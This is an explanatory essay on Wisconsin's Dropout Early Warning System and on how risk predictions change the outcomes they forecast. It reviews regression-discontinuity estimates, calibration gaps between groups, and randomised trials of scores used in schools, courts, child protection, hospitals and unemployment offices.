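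The Wisconsin Department of Public Instruction's *Dropout Early Warning System (DEWS)* reports that about 6,000 students were dropping out each year, most of them in eleventh or twelfth grade. The signs typically appeared in the middle grades, when schools still had time to act, so the system made its predictions early. *Of Needles and Haystacks*, a 2015 paper on the system's design, reports predictions for over 225,000 students in grades six to nine.

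The model used more than 40 features. Some described the student, such as test scores, attendance, suspensions, changes of school, race, gender, disability and whether the family's income was low enough for free or reduced-price lunches. Others described the student's year group, such as its size and average test scores. Each student's score was the estimated probability of graduating within four years of starting high school, with a margin of error of about 0.03 for nearly everyone. The department gave each student one of three labels by comparing the score, plus or minus the margin, with a threshold of 0.785.

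| Label | Rule | Score, with a margin of 0.03 | Share of students | Graduated on time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High risk | Score plus margin is below 0.785 | Below 0.755 | 11% | Under 70% |
| Moderate risk | The range includes 0.785 | 0.755 to 0.815 | 6% | 83% |
| Low risk | Score minus margin is above 0.785 | Above 0.815 | 83% | Nearly 97% |

The Wisconsin Department of Public Instruction put the scores online and advised schools to start with the high-risk students, but schools could ignore both the scores and the advice. They could also set their own threshold, according to the department's *WISEdash for Districts Dropout Early Warning System (DEWS) Dashboards*. The main users were high-school counsellors deciding which of their new ninth-graders needed attention. Between 2018 and 2021, about two-thirds of districts logged in at least once a year, and larger districts and those with lower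 graduation rates did so more often. But logging in is weak evidence of use. In an informal survey by The Markup, only 38% of the 80 districts that replied said they used the predictions. One superintendent recalled that the department "just handed us the data and said, 'Figure it out.'"

The Wisconsin Department of Public Instruction withdrew the scores on 12 October 2023, six months after The Markup's investigation. Its letter to districts called this a pause while it explored tools that would better meet schools' current needs. In August 2026 its website still said that it was evaluating the system's future. In 2024–25, 92% of students graduated on time, the highest rate since the current measure began in 2009–10, according to the department's *New, certified student data available on DPI's WISEdash Public Portal*. But those students were in middle school while DEWS was still running,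 so the high rate is not evidence that the system was useless.

### A warning that is supposed to be wrong

The department told PBS Wisconsin, in *Todd Feathers on the Wisconsin Dropout Early Warning System* (2023), that DEWS predicted the future "in order to change course in the present". A high-risk label gives a student priority for tutoring or counselling, which is meant to keep the prediction from coming true.

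Labelling a student high-risk can also do harm. Students told The Markup that the label was stigmatising and discouraging. None of the students it interviewed had known the system existed, so any harm would have come mostly through teachers who had seen the label and expected less of them. Some schools also used the scores for purposes other than extra help. Middle schools in Racine, for example, once used them to choose students for a "Violence Free Zone" programme, which included sending disruptive students to a separate classroom. A study of graduation rates can measure only the net effect of the extra help, the lower expectations and these other uses.

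### Comparing students at the cutoff

Comparing students just above and below a cutoff is a fairer test of the label's effect than comparing graduation rates across all students by label. The broader comparison would make the warnings look very harmful, because high-risk students graduate much less often than the rest, but they would have done so without any label. Suppose one student has a score of 75.4% and another 75.6%, each with a margin of 3 points. Adding the margin gives 78.4% and 78.6%, so the first student is high-risk and the second moderate. If students like the first graduate noticeably more often than students like the second, the label is the likely reason.

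Perdomo and colleagues write u for the score plus its margin, and take only students whose u is within 0.01 of the threshold. They then fit a straight line to the graduation outcomes on each side:

Y = α + τH + γ(u − 0.785) + βH(u − 0.785) + error.

Here Y is 1 if the student graduated on time, and H is 1 if the label was high-risk. The γ term lets graduation rise with the score, and the β term lets the rate differ for high-risk students. The estimated effect of a high-risk label is τ, the gap between the two lines at the threshold. The same calculation with the score minus its margin gives the effect of a moderate label compared with a low one.

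Like any regression discontinuity, this one is valid only if the graduation rate that students would have under either label changes smoothly at the threshold. It might not if schools had moved particular students across the threshold, but Perdomo and colleagues found no sign of this. Scores did not bunch on either side, and students just above and just below the threshold were similar in attendance, race, family income and disability.

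| Comparison | Distance from threshold | Students | Change in graduation rate (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High instead of moderate risk | 0.01 | 1,888 | +4.8 | −2.0 to 11.6 |
| High instead of moderate risk | 0.005 | 952 | +5.7 | −4.0 to 15.5 |
| High instead of moderate risk | 0.02 | 3,461 | +2.4 | −2.5 to 7.3 |
| Moderate instead of low risk | 0.01 | 2,746 | +2.2 | −2.7 to 7.1 |
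| Moderate instead of low risk | 0.02 | 5,264 | +1.9 | −1.7 to 5.5 |

The first and fourth rows are the main results. Perdomo and colleagues consider their conclusions robust to the choice of distance, which is fair because every interval includes zero. But the estimate for the high-risk label halves when the distance doubles. A wider band includes more students, which reduces noise, but a straight line fits them less well, which adds bias. The 4.8-point estimate is therefore rough.

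### What the estimates leave open

An increase of 4.8 points would be substantial, about the difference in graduation rate between a Wisconsin school at the 35th percentile and one at the 85th. The results are compatible with a benefit of that size, twice that size, or none at all. They make it unlikely that a high-risk label did serious harm on balance to students near the cutoff, or that it raised their graduation rate by much more than 12 points. At a lower confidence level of 75%, the interval runs from 0.8 to 8.7 points and excludes zero.

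The Markup reported before publication that the researchers had found "no effect" on students labelled high-risk, but that was an overstatement. With this much noise, a study has only about a 30% chance of detecting a true effect of 5 points. To raise that chance to 80%, it would need about 7,000 students near the cutoff, nearly four times as many as Wisconsin had. García Mathewson later wrote more accurately, in *Dropout Risk System Under Scrutiny After The Markup Report*, that the label may not have helped, because the researchers couldn't rule out an effect of zero.

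Results for subgroups are even noisier. The estimated effect of a high-risk label was almost exactly zero for girls, 1.8 points for non-white students and 2.8 points for students who qualified for free or reduced-price lunches. Given the overall figure, the effect for boys would be about 8 points, but the samples are too small to show that boys and girls responded differently.

All of these figures describe students close to the cutoff. The main comparison covers 1,888 students, less than 1% of those in the data. Students with a score of 30% always got a high-risk label, so these records can't show how they would have fared with a moderate-risk one. The high-risk label may have helped them more than it helped students near the cutoff because they needed more help, or less because the available help wasn't enough.

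The comparison is also between two labels, not between having DEWS and not having it. A counsellor who ignored the labels and worked through the list from the lowest score upwards might have helped many students, but she would have treated those at 75.4% and 75.6% alike, and the estimate would be zero. It would also be zero in a school that set its own threshold. Even where counsellors followed the labels, the estimate averages over students who got extra help and those who didn't. If a high-risk label brought help to one more student in four, and the help raised that student's chance of graduating by 20 points, the average effect would be 5 points.

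Perdomo and colleagues restricted the comparison to districts that logged in during every year covered by the login records. But those records begin in 2018, when the students in the study were already in high school. A district that looked at its scores in 2019 may not have done so when these students started high school.

They also tried predicting from predictions, the method of Mendler-Dünner and colleagues, treating the year-to-year differences between DEWS models as a source of randomness. Adding the DEWS score and label to the students' features left the squared error at 0.052. But this test would have missed an effect as large as the one the cutoffs suggest. If the high-risk label raised graduation by 5 percentage points for the 11% of students who received it, knowing the label could reduce the squared error by at most about 0.0003, and the margin of error on each squared-error figure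 was 0.002.

### Good rankings and low scores

DEWS ranked students reasonably well. Its AUC was 0.80, somewhat below the 0.86 that its designers had expected, and roughly 30% of high-risk students failed to graduate on time, compared with 3% of low-risk ones. The Markup described the same figures as DEWS being wrong nearly three-quarters of the time when it predicted that a student wouldn't graduate. But DEWS labeled students high risk when their estimated chance of graduating was below about 75%, so a student with a 70% chance would get the label and still probably graduate. The criticism applies more to the label than to the model, since a busy teacher who sees "high risk" in red may well assume that the student will drop out.

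The predicted probabilities of graduating were much too low. About 80% of white students with scores around 35% graduated, the same rate as for non-white students with scores around 60%. The scores were more accurate for non-white students, but this put them at a disadvantage. If a counsellor with limited time starts from the lowest score, a white student at 35% comes before a non-white student at 60%, although both are equally likely to graduate. Perdomo and colleagues found the same pattern for students with disabilities and those from poorer families. They could not tell whether it had widened the gaps in graduation, because that depends on how schools used the ranking and whether the help worked.

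This is consistent with The Markup's finding that false alarms were more common for Black and Hispanic students. A larger share of these students are at risk, so even if every score were exactly right, a larger share of those who graduate would have been labeled high-risk at some point.

Part of the gap between scores and outcomes could be a sign of success, because a correct warning looks too pessimistic when it leads to effective help. When PBS Wisconsin's interviewer raised this possibility, Todd Feathers, who reported The Markup's investigation, replied that the researchers had tested for it and found no impact. But their test measured the effect of changing labels at the cutoff.

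Even so, help is unlikely to explain most of the gap, which is about 45 points for white students, while the upper end of the interval at the cutoff is under 12. The difference between groups is also hard to explain by help. White students graduated more often than non-white students with the same score, and therefore the same label, so the label would have had to bring white students much more effective help.

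More ordinary causes probably contributed to the gap. Each year's model learned from students several years older. The eighth-grade model for 2020–21, for example, used students who were in eighth grade between 2011–12 and 2015–16, so its scores would be too low if graduation had become more common since. The department may also have made a mistake in building its model, because Perdomo and colleagues trained their own models on similar data and got well-calibrated results. But their models learned from outcomes that already included any effect of the help, so their results don't rule out such an effect. One could learn more by checking districts that never opened the scores, where the gap should be smaller if help caused it.

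### Whether schools need individual scores

Perdomo and colleagues' most radical argument assumes that help does work. They trained two models on about 160,000 students and tested them on another 40,000. One model used everything known about each student. The other used only facts about the student's surroundings, such as the school's average test scores, the district's spending and local incomes, so it could not distinguish between two classmates. Among the 11% of students each model rated most at risk, 61% graduated on time in the group chosen with individual data, compared with 68% in the group chosen without it.

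Suppose that help raises a student's chance of graduating by 5 percentage points, unless the student was already almost certain to graduate. Each grade has about 65,000 students, so helping 11% of them, or about 7,150, would produce about 360 more graduates. The better model identifies needier students, but the number of extra graduates would be the same with either model.

The result depends on that fixed 5 points. If help instead prevented one in eight dropouts in each group, it would prevent about 350 in the group chosen with individual data and 290 in the group chosen by their surroundings. Perdomo and colleagues suggest that help could also do more for the second group, because those students had better attendance and test scores and might need only a small push. Choosing between these possibilities requires evidence on who benefits, which the estimates at the cutoffs can't provide because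 both cutoffs lie within a narrow range of scores.

Surroundings predict so much because Wisconsin's schools are heavily segregated by race and income. Five high schools, out of more than 500, account for 10% of the state's dropouts. About 70% of their students graduate, over two-thirds are Black or Hispanic, and more than 90% qualify for free or reduced-price lunches. Raising the graduation rate at these five schools to the state average of 90% would cut the state's dropouts by about 7%. Perdomo and colleagues warn against assuming that the same would hold in a place as different as New York City.

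A state that targets schools instead of individual students can also offer help that it can't give to one student, such as smaller classes or better buildings. It can act when children first enrol, years before they have test scores, and it doesn't need to score any individual. Mia Townsend, a student who had attended schools on the north side of Milwaukee, argued similarly in The Markup's *We're Not Living a Predicted Life* (2023) that the state should use its figures to improve "higher-risk" areas instead of labelling children.

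American civil-rights law also requires a government that treats people differently by race to show that doing so is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. Preventing dropouts is such an interest, but lawyers at the Center for Democracy & Technology and the American Civil Liberties Union told García Mathewson that using race is hard to defend if the system has no demonstrable benefit. One of them recommended using aggregate data wherever it would work equally well.

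A model that gives every student in a school the same score can miss struggling students in good schools. About 10% of the students in the test had less than a 90% chance of graduating according to the individual model but were not among those the other model picked out. Perdomo and colleagues reply that counsellors in such schools have fewer students at risk and more time for each. A harder problem is that counsellors used DEWS to choose among students in the same school, and a model that scores them all the same can't help with that. In a school where 70% graduate, somebody still has to work out which students make up the other 30%. Attendance and grades may be enough for that, and when the department withdrew DEWS it told schools to keep using their local data.

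Perdomo and colleagues consider it easier to identify students who need help than to provide help that reliably changes how their lives turn out. Such help is scarce, and a more accurate score would not provide more of it. The department's original request for $20 million would have paid for some.

### The case against predicting individuals

Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023) extend this kind of doubt well beyond schools in *Against Predictive Optimization*. They define *predictive optimization* as using machine learning to predict something about a person's future and then making a decision about that person based on the prediction. They collected 47 possible examples from 387 reports, articles and web pages and studied eight in detail, including a system that predicts which college students will drop out. They raise seven objections and find at least partial evidence for each in all eight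 cases. DEWS was not among the eight, and some of the objections apply to it better than others.

| Objection | In Wisconsin |
|---|---|
| A good prediction may not lead to a good decision | The score measures risk, not how much a student would gain from help |
| The outcome predicted is not quite what matters | A student who graduates in five years counts the same as one who never does |
| The training data differ from the people scored | Each model learned from students several years older |
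| Social outcomes are hard to predict | Most high-risk students graduated, though they were about ten times as likely as low-risk students not to |
| Errors fall unequally on different groups | White students ranked ahead of non-white students with the same chance of graduating |
| People cannot contest the result | The students whom The Markup interviewed had never heard of the system |
| People game the measure | Scores showed no bunching at the cutoffs, and a student has little reason to seek a warning |

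Wang and colleagues conclude that such systems are illegitimate by default, and that developers should have to show a system avoids these problems before anyone uses it. At present, critics usually have to prove harm. Who has the burden of proof matters a lot in a case like Wisconsin's, where ten years of records weren't enough to establish whether the label did any good. Neither a department required to show a benefit nor a critic required to show that there was none could have done so.

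They also accept that a system that hands out opportunities needs less justification than one that imposes burdens such as detention. DEWS was meant to give students extra help, which counts in its favour, but a government ran it and families could not opt out of being scored. The definition would not cover ranking whole schools, because that makes no decision about an individual.

The two papers disagree about whether technical changes to a model can fix unequal performance between groups. Wang and colleagues argue that they can't, while Perdomo and colleagues think that newer training methods could correct the miscalibration that put white students first. Perdomo and colleagues are probably right about the ranking, but a fairer ranking wouldn't change the students' schools.

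One of the two main arguments for prediction comes from Jon Kleinberg and colleagues, who argued that many policy problems resemble deciding whether to take an umbrella. Taking one doesn't affect the rain, so a forecast is all you need. Wang and colleagues reply that they have found no real problem for which a forecast was enough to identify the best action. It isn't enough for dropout warnings, because the tutoring is supposed to change the outcome.

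Rebecca Johnson and Simone Zhang argue that the alternative to an algorithm may be worse. Without one, agencies tend to use crude categories, such as veterans or people with incomes below some line, that nobody has tested and that organised groups can lobby to join. Wang and colleagues accept much of this, but point out that agencies could test such rules too, and that a simple formula worked out by hand is often about as accurate as machine learning.

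By 2025 the positions had moved closer together. The review by Liu and colleagues, which Perdomo and all four critics co-wrote, recommends that institutions compare each system with what they would otherwise do, including spending the money on something else. It doesn't call for abandoning predictions about individuals, and it cites successes as well as failures. In a randomised trial at Georgia State University, for example, data-driven advising raised the graduation rate by 7 percentage points.

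Wang and colleagues' suggestions include a partial lottery, which picks at random among everyone who meets a minimum standard. Wisconsin's schools could have used one whenever they had more high-risk students than tutoring places. Counsellors would not have had to rely on small differences between unreliable scores. Comparing the students who were picked with those who weren't would also have shown whether the tutoring worked, both for students far below the cutoff and for those near it.

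## What experiments that randomise predictions show

A lottery for tutoring places would test the tutoring, but not how a warning changes what a counsellor does. To measure that, researchers have to vary the predictions that people see. They have done this in classrooms, courts, hospitals and child-protection offices. Some of their results look contradictory, partly because they randomised different things.

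| What researchers randomise | What the difference in outcomes measures |
|---|---|
| The content of the prediction | The effect of issuing one prediction instead of another |
| Who sees the model's real prediction | The effect of showing staff these predictions instead of none |
| Which schools or offices get the system | The effect of the whole package, including training, staff time and competition for places |

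Randomising what a prediction says lets researchers estimate its causal effect, E[Y | do(Ŷ = a)] − E[Y | do(Ŷ = b)], directly. Randomising whether anyone sees the prediction averages the effects of all the model's predictions, so the result can be zero even if each prediction changes somebody's outcome. Suppose teachers push pupils with good forecasts harder, which raises their chance of graduating by 4 percentage points, and give up on pupils with poor forecasts, which lowers theirs by 4. If the groups are the same size, showing teachers the forecasts has no average effect. Because the model scores every pupil, researchers can still find both effects by comparing pupils with the same score whose teachers did and did not see it.

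### Teachers who expected pupils to bloom

In the best-known experiment on content, the psychologist Robert Rosenthal and the school principal Lenore Jacobson told teachers at a Californian elementary school that a new test had identified children who were about to bloom. The test was an ordinary intelligence test, and the researchers had picked about a fifth of the pupils at random. In *Pygmalion in the Classroom* (1968), they reported that after eight months the 65 "bloomers" had gained 12.2 IQ points and the other 255 children had gained 8.4. The difference was 3.8 points, and their one-tailed p-value of 0.02 implies a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.2 to 7.4 points.

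Most of the difference came from the first two grades. The bloomers gained about 15 points more than their classmates in first grade and about 10 more in second. Those grades included only 19 bloomers, and critics objected that the test was poorly suited to young children, since some of their starting scores were implausibly low.

Stephen Raudenbush pooled 18 such experiments in 1984 and found an average effect of about 0.11 standard deviations, or less than 2 IQ points. The effect was larger when teachers had known the pupils for two weeks or less, and close to zero when they had known them longer. This fits Mertens's credibility condition, since a teacher who has watched a child for a term has little reason to believe a stranger's forecast. Jussim and Harber (2005), in *Teacher Expectations and Self-Fulfilling Prophecies*, concluded that the effects are real but usually small, and more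 likely to fade than to build up over the years. Teachers' expectations predict pupils' results mainly because the expectations are accurate. Jussim and Harber left open the possibility that effects are larger for pupils from stigmatised groups.

These experiments provide only limited evidence about the effects of dropout warnings. Rosenthal and Jacobson gave teachers only favourable predictions, and a false "high risk" label might have a larger or smaller effect than a false favourable one. A real score also usually matches what the teacher already sees, so she can believe it more easily but has less reason to change anything.

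### Giving judges a risk score

Most modern trials randomise who sees the prediction and leave the prediction itself unchanged. In Dane County, Wisconsin, researchers tested the Public Safety Assessment, the pretrial risk scores described earlier, from mid-2017 to the end of 2019. A court employee numbered the cases as they arrived, and staff gave the judge a printout of the scores with a recommendation about bail only if the number was even. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) analysed 1,891 cases from the first year.

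*Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger trial of the same scores, with 9,855 cases in four Utah counties. Judges there made the first bail decision from written files, without a hearing. The researchers randomised by defendant, so a person arrested twice stayed in the same group. The differences and intervals below are calculated from the counts and percentages in the two papers.

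| Place and outcome | Without the score | With the score | Difference (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dane: no cash bail | 74.8% | 74.4% | −0.4 | −4.3 to 3.5 |
| Dane: new crime | 28.0% | 27.3% | −0.7 | −4.7 to 3.4 |
| Dane: new violent crime | 5.2% | 6.3% | +1.1 | −1.0 to 3.2 |
| Dane: missed court | 29.3% | 29.7% | +0.5 | −3.6 to 4.6 |
| Utah: no cash bail | 18.3% | 23.6% | +5.3 | 3.7 to 6.9 |
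| Utah: new crime | 16.3% | 17.1% | +0.8 | −0.6 to 2.3 |

The scores influenced the judge in Dane County. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, found that the judge agreed with the recommendation in about 76% of cases after seeing it and 70% otherwise, a difference of 5.6 points with an interval of about 1.7 to 9.5. The overall rate of cash bail barely changed, because harsher decisions for some defendants roughly offset more lenient ones for others.

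In Utah, the changes in judges' decisions did not cancel out, because judges there were much harsher than the score's recommendations. They demanded cash bail despite a recommendation to release in 52.7% of all cases when they did not have the score, and in 46.1% when they did. In Dane County, when the judge and the recommendation disagreed, the recommendation was usually harsher. The same scores therefore led to more releases in Utah but not in Dane County, because the judges' usual decisions differed.

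Whether the judge's decisions became more accurate is harder to tell. Ben-Michael and colleagues count two errors: releasing somebody who then offends, and demanding bail from somebody who would not have offended if released without it. Nobody can observe the second error, which is the selective-labels problem again. But randomisation makes it possible to estimate the change in it. Let D = 1 mean cash bail, and let Y(0) be 1 if the defendant would offend when released without it. Then

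P(D = 1, Y(0) = 0) = P(Y(0) = 0) − P(D = 0, Y(0) = 0).

The first term on the right is the share of defendants who would behave well without bail. We don't know this share, but random assignment should make it the same in both groups, so it cancels when we subtract one group from the other. In Dane County, of the 943 defendants whose judge did not have the score, 494 (52.4%) were released and then committed no new crime. With the score, it was 503 of 948 (53.1%), so unnecessary bail fell by about 0.7 percentage points. The share who were released and then offended fell from 22.4% to 21.3%. The two kinds of error together fell by 1.7 points, but the interval runs from a fall of 9 points to a rise of more than 5. Using slightly updated data, Ben-Michael and colleagues also found no significant improvement.

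This calculation assumes that the score affects a defendant's behaviour only through the judge's decision. That might not hold if the judge told the defendant what the score predicted. In Dane County the prosecuting and defence lawyers also had the printout, so they could have mentioned it too. The simple comparison of outcomes in the table is valid even if the assumption fails.

*Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Griffin, Danser and colleagues, 2024) gives the final Dane County results after two years of follow-up. Among defendants whose risk of new crime scored 5 out of 6, 45% avoided cash bail when the judge had the score, compared with 58% when the judge didn't. Across all defendants, 28% committed a new crime when the judge had the score and 27% when the judge didn't. Griffin and colleagues conclude that the system "simply had no effect" on outcomes.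 That is too strong, because a result that isn't statistically significant doesn't rule out an effect, but a large effect on crime looks unlikely. Dyevre's review of the wider evidence on courts, *Man and Machine* (2026), likewise concludes that such tools have had at most modest effects on judges' decisions.

A judge can also apply what she learns from the scores to cases without them, the same problem that can spoil a hospital's hold-out group. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) uses the Dane County data to simulate spreading the scored cases over additional judges, and shows that the scores' estimated effect on decisions depends on how a trial assigns cases to judges. An effect measured when a judge sees scores for half her cases may therefore differ from the effect when she sees them for all.

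### Deciding which families to investigate

The strongest evidence of benefit comes from child protection. In *Better Together?*, Grimon and Mills (2025) worked with a large Colorado county where teams of about five social workers decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. A model scored each child from 1 to 20 for the chance that the authorities would remove the child from home within two years. Between November 2020 and March 2022, they randomised households so that workers could see scores for only some families. The trial covered 4,681 children, and families reported again kept their original assignment.

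The researchers judged the system by hospital records, which the county's decisions could not directly alter. They combined six measures, such as injuries and avoidable emergency visits, into an index of harm. Access to the score lowered the index by 0.050 standard deviations, with a 95% interval of about 0.001 to 0.099. Injury admissions fell by 21%, or 0.034 per child from an average of 0.166, but the 95% interval for this change runs from a fall of 0.071 to a rise of 0.003.

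The confidence interval for the main result only just excludes zero. Grimon and Mills had registered the six measures in advance but not the index, and a simpler count of hospital visits gave a p-value of 0.10. However, all six measures moved in the right direction, and a temporary fault provided an accidental check. Workers tried to open the score for 11% of the children in the treatment group but could not because of the fault, and those children fared about as well as the control group.

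The social workers investigated more of the children who later turned out to be at risk of harm and fewer of those in better health, without investigating more families overall or more of the children with high scores. Notes from their meetings suggest that the score summarised a family's history, which left the workers free to consider what had changed. Because a high score did not simply trigger an investigation, comparing children just above and below a cutoff, as in Wisconsin, would probably have missed the benefit.

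The trial provides little evidence about whether the scores changed the outcome they predicted, removal from home. Only 2% of the children were removed, and the researchers estimated that they had about a one in five chance of detecting even a 15% change.

In a newer trial that points in the same direction, Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo (2026), in *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector*, randomised whether supervisors in Northampton County saw a risk score for 4,752 child referrals over 14 months. Here the supervisors did act on high scores. Children at the highest predicted risk received more services and more foster-care placements, and later reports of maltreatment fell. If a score predicts placement, as the one in Colorado did, a response like this makes the score partly self-fulfilling while helping to prevent the harm that the score is meant to indicate. An evaluator who checked only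 placements would see the model's accuracy improve without learning whether the children were safer.

### Kidney alerts

Hospitals have run many trials of alerts for acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function. These alerts are a borderline case of prediction, since they go off when a blood test shows that damage has begun. But like a risk score, they are meant to warn a doctor in time to prevent something worse.

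In an early trial at one American hospital, doctors received alerts about acute kidney injury for 1,201 patients and none for another 1,192. *A narrative review of the impact of interventions in acute kidney injury* reports that the alerts didn't change how doctors managed the condition. The odds of death were 1.16 times as high with alerts as without them (confidence interval 0.81 to 1.68).

*Electronic health record alerts for acute kidney injury* (Wilson, Martin and colleagues, 2021) then reported a trial with 6,030 patients at six hospitals. Within two weeks, 21.3% of patients with alerts and 20.9% of those without had got worse, needed dialysis or died. The relative risk was 1.02, with an interval of 0.93 to 1.13. At the two non-teaching hospitals, 15.6% of patients with alerts died, compared with 8.6% of those without. Those hospitals supplied only about an eighth of the patients, and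 nobody has explained the difference. It may be partly chance, but it is still a serious reason not to assume that accurate information is harmless.

*Electronic Alert Systems for Patients With Acute Kidney Injury* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, 2024) pooled 13 studies with 41,837 patients. The results showed no reduction in deaths with alerts, although the injury was less likely to get worse. Doctors also called in kidney specialists more often and used more dialysis.

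### Whole schools, and people with tied scores

Randomising whole schools prevents flagged pupils and the control group from competing for the same tutors, but it requires many schools.

Faria and colleagues (2017), in *Getting students on track for graduation*, randomly assigned 73 high schools in the American Midwest to adopt an early warning system or carry on as usual. After a year, 10% of students in the schools with the system were chronically absent, compared with 14% in the other schools, and 21% had failed a course, compared with 26%. The researchers detected no effect on suspensions or the share of students with low grades overall. Mac Iver and colleagues (2019) ran a similar trial of ninth-grade warning teams in 41 high schools and found no clear improvement in attendance or course passing.

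These trials are less precise than trials that assign the same number of students individually, because students in the same school tend to have similar results. Faria and colleagues had nearly 38,000 students, or about 516 per school. If 5% of the variation in an outcome lies between schools, their estimate is about as precise as one from 38,000/(1 + 515 × 0.05), or about 1,400, individually assigned students. A year is also too short to measure graduation. And since the schools received a package of data, training and regular team meetings, the meetings may have improved attendance more than the warnings did.

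Kentucky's unemployment office produced a cleaner experiment almost by accident. It scored people claiming benefits by how long they were likely to stay on them, grouped the scores into 20 bands, and required people in the highest bands to attend re-employment services. Each local office filled its places from the highest band down, choosing at random when a band had more people than places left. In *Is the Threat of Reemployment Services More Effective than the Services Themselves?*, Black, Smith and colleagues (2003) compared 1,236 people chosen at random with 745 who were passed over.

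The people the offices chose claimed benefits for 2.2 fewer weeks, with an interval of roughly 1.2 to 3.2, and earned about $1,050 more over the following year, though the earnings estimate is much less certain. For them, the forecast of a long spell on benefits was partly self-negating. Many left the benefit rolls soon after the letter telling them to attend, before they had received any services, so the requirement itself seems to have caused much of the effect.

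Because offices had different numbers of places each week, the ties fell at many different scores. Black and colleagues used this variation, which Wisconsin's cutoffs lacked, to test whether people with longer predicted spells gained more, and found that they generally did not.

### Why some predictions change nothing

A score cannot affect a decision that people have already made. For *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026) transcribed videos of caseworkers in Douglas County, Colorado, discussing 207 reports of maltreatment. Some teams had access to a score from 1 to 20, much like the one Grimon and Mills tested.

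When the score matched their judgment, the caseworkers welcomed it and moved on. They ignored scores in the middle of the range, and one called a 12 "a very neutral number". When they disagreed with a score, they usually explained it away, often by saying that the model gave too much weight to a family's past. The researchers found only two cases in which a high score changed the decision, and no association between scores and decisions (p = 0.72). That test alone is weak evidence that workers ignored the scores. The social workers in Grimon and Mills's trial didn't investigate high-scoring children more often either, yet the scores seem to have helped there.

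The order of events may explain some of the difference between the two counties. In Douglas County, caseworkers had instructions to open the score after they had discussed the report and reached an assessment. In Grimon and Mills's county, a team member read out the score after everyone had heard the allegation but before they discussed it. People may use a number more readily before they have settled on an answer. Nobody has tested this explanation by randomising the order. Such a trial would cost little, and everyone would still see the score.

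Staff may also act on a prediction without changing the outcome, because the action doesn't work. Li, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Automated Electronic Alert for the Care and Outcomes of Adults*, combined an alert for kidney injury with a standard set of recommended treatments in a trial of 2,208 patients. Doctors diagnosed and treated the injury more often, but the patients did no better. *Impact of an Electronic Alert in Combination with a Care Bundle* reports fewer deaths after a South American teaching hospital introduced a similar combination. It compares patients before and after the change, so other improvements at the hospital could explain the result.

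A more specific instruction may help. *A randomized clinical trial assessing the effect of automated medication-targeted alerts* (Wilson, Yamamoto and colleagues, 2023) tested alerts that named which of a patient's drugs might be harming the kidneys. Doctors who got the alerts stopped the drugs somewhat more often, and 23.1% of their patients got worse, needed dialysis or died, compared with 25.3% under usual care. The interval for the relative risk was 0.83 to 1.01, which just includes 1, the value for no effect.

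Bail may be another action that rarely works. Griffin and colleagues estimate that only about 5% of the people arrested in Dane County would behave differently depending on the bail decision. If a score changes the decision for 13 in every hundred defendants, and bail deters 5% of those 13, the score prevents at most 0.65 crimes per hundred defendants. A trial would need more than 70,000 defendants in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect this small. Griffin and colleagues' other explanation is that the scores did not separate risky defendants from safe ones very well.

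In their Utah paper, Imai and colleagues apply the earlier distinction between risk and benefit to bail. They propose *triage scores*, which would consider what a defendant would do with and without bail, including cases in which bail makes matters worse. Building such a score requires evidence about which defendants respond to bail.

Researchers can gather that evidence by randomising help at several levels of risk. *Breaking the Cycle of Incarceration With Targeted Mental Health Outreach* (2025) describes such a trial in Johnson County, where a model ranks about 27,000 people with a recent jail booking. The researchers assigned each person to the outreach or control group once, then sorted people into high, medium and low risk tiers every month. If outreach prevents more returns to jail in the medium tier than in the high one, the county should not simply start with the people ranked highest.

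### OPAB and the size of an experiment

In July 2026, Gower-Winter and Krempl published a general test called Outcome Performativity A/B Detection, or OPAB. An institution tosses a coin to give each person one of two predictions, such as "will default" or "will repay", then waits and compares the two groups' outcomes. It can do this while still collecting data, before training a model.

The sample-size formula given earlier comes from the chi-squared test, which measures how far the results are from what we would expect if the predictions made no difference. If 70% of people repay after one prediction and 75% after the other, the formula gives about 613 people per group.

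A study of the size that the formula gives has only about an even chance of detecting the effect, because the typical result falls exactly on the threshold for significance. For an 80% chance, we replace the 3.84 in the formula with (1.96 + 0.84)², or about 7.85, which gives about 1,250 people per group. The added 0.84 allows for results that fall below the typical one by chance. If the true difference were 2.5 points, the institution would need about 5,100 people per group.

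Gower-Winter and Krempl tried the test on records from a Japanese fashion website that had placed recommended items at random positions on the page. They treated the position as the prediction and a click as the outcome. Position had a significant effect in the men's section (p = 0.014) but not in the women's (p = 0.87). The test compared positions within each section, not the sections with each other, so it does not establish that men and women respond differently. The effect in the men's section was tiny, and even with samples of 100,000 the test detected it only 52% of the time.

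OPAB can miss large effects if they point in opposite directions. In the earlier example of a warning that helped half the pupils and discouraged the rest, the overall graduation rate was the same with or without the warning, so the test would detect no effect. Gower-Winter and Krempl acknowledge that a negative result cannot rule out performativity in such cases. The test also has to wait for the outcomes, which can take years.

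A more awkward problem is that a prediction changes outcomes only if somebody believes it. Loan officers who know that the scores were assigned at random will ignore them, and the test will show no effect even if real scores would have had a large one. If the bank hides the randomisation, it has to deceive its own staff.

### When randomising predictions is ethical

Giving people false predictions is harder to justify than withholding true ones. Rosenthal and Jacobson deceived the teachers, but they only named children as promising. If they had named random children as likely to fail, the experiment would have been more relevant to dropout warnings but much harder to defend. No benefit to science could justify assigning a grim prognosis at random to the coma patients described earlier.

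Randomising only among people with tied scores avoids the deception. Kentucky's offices had more people than places, and the scores gave no reason to prefer one person in the band to another, so choosing by lot was at least as fair as any other method. A school could do something similar with pupils whose scores have a margin of error that includes the cutoff, since the model can't reliably place them on either side. Every pupil would keep their real score, and only the label would be random. The result would apply only to pupils near the cutoff, unless the cutoff varied between schools as the ties did between Kentucky's offices.

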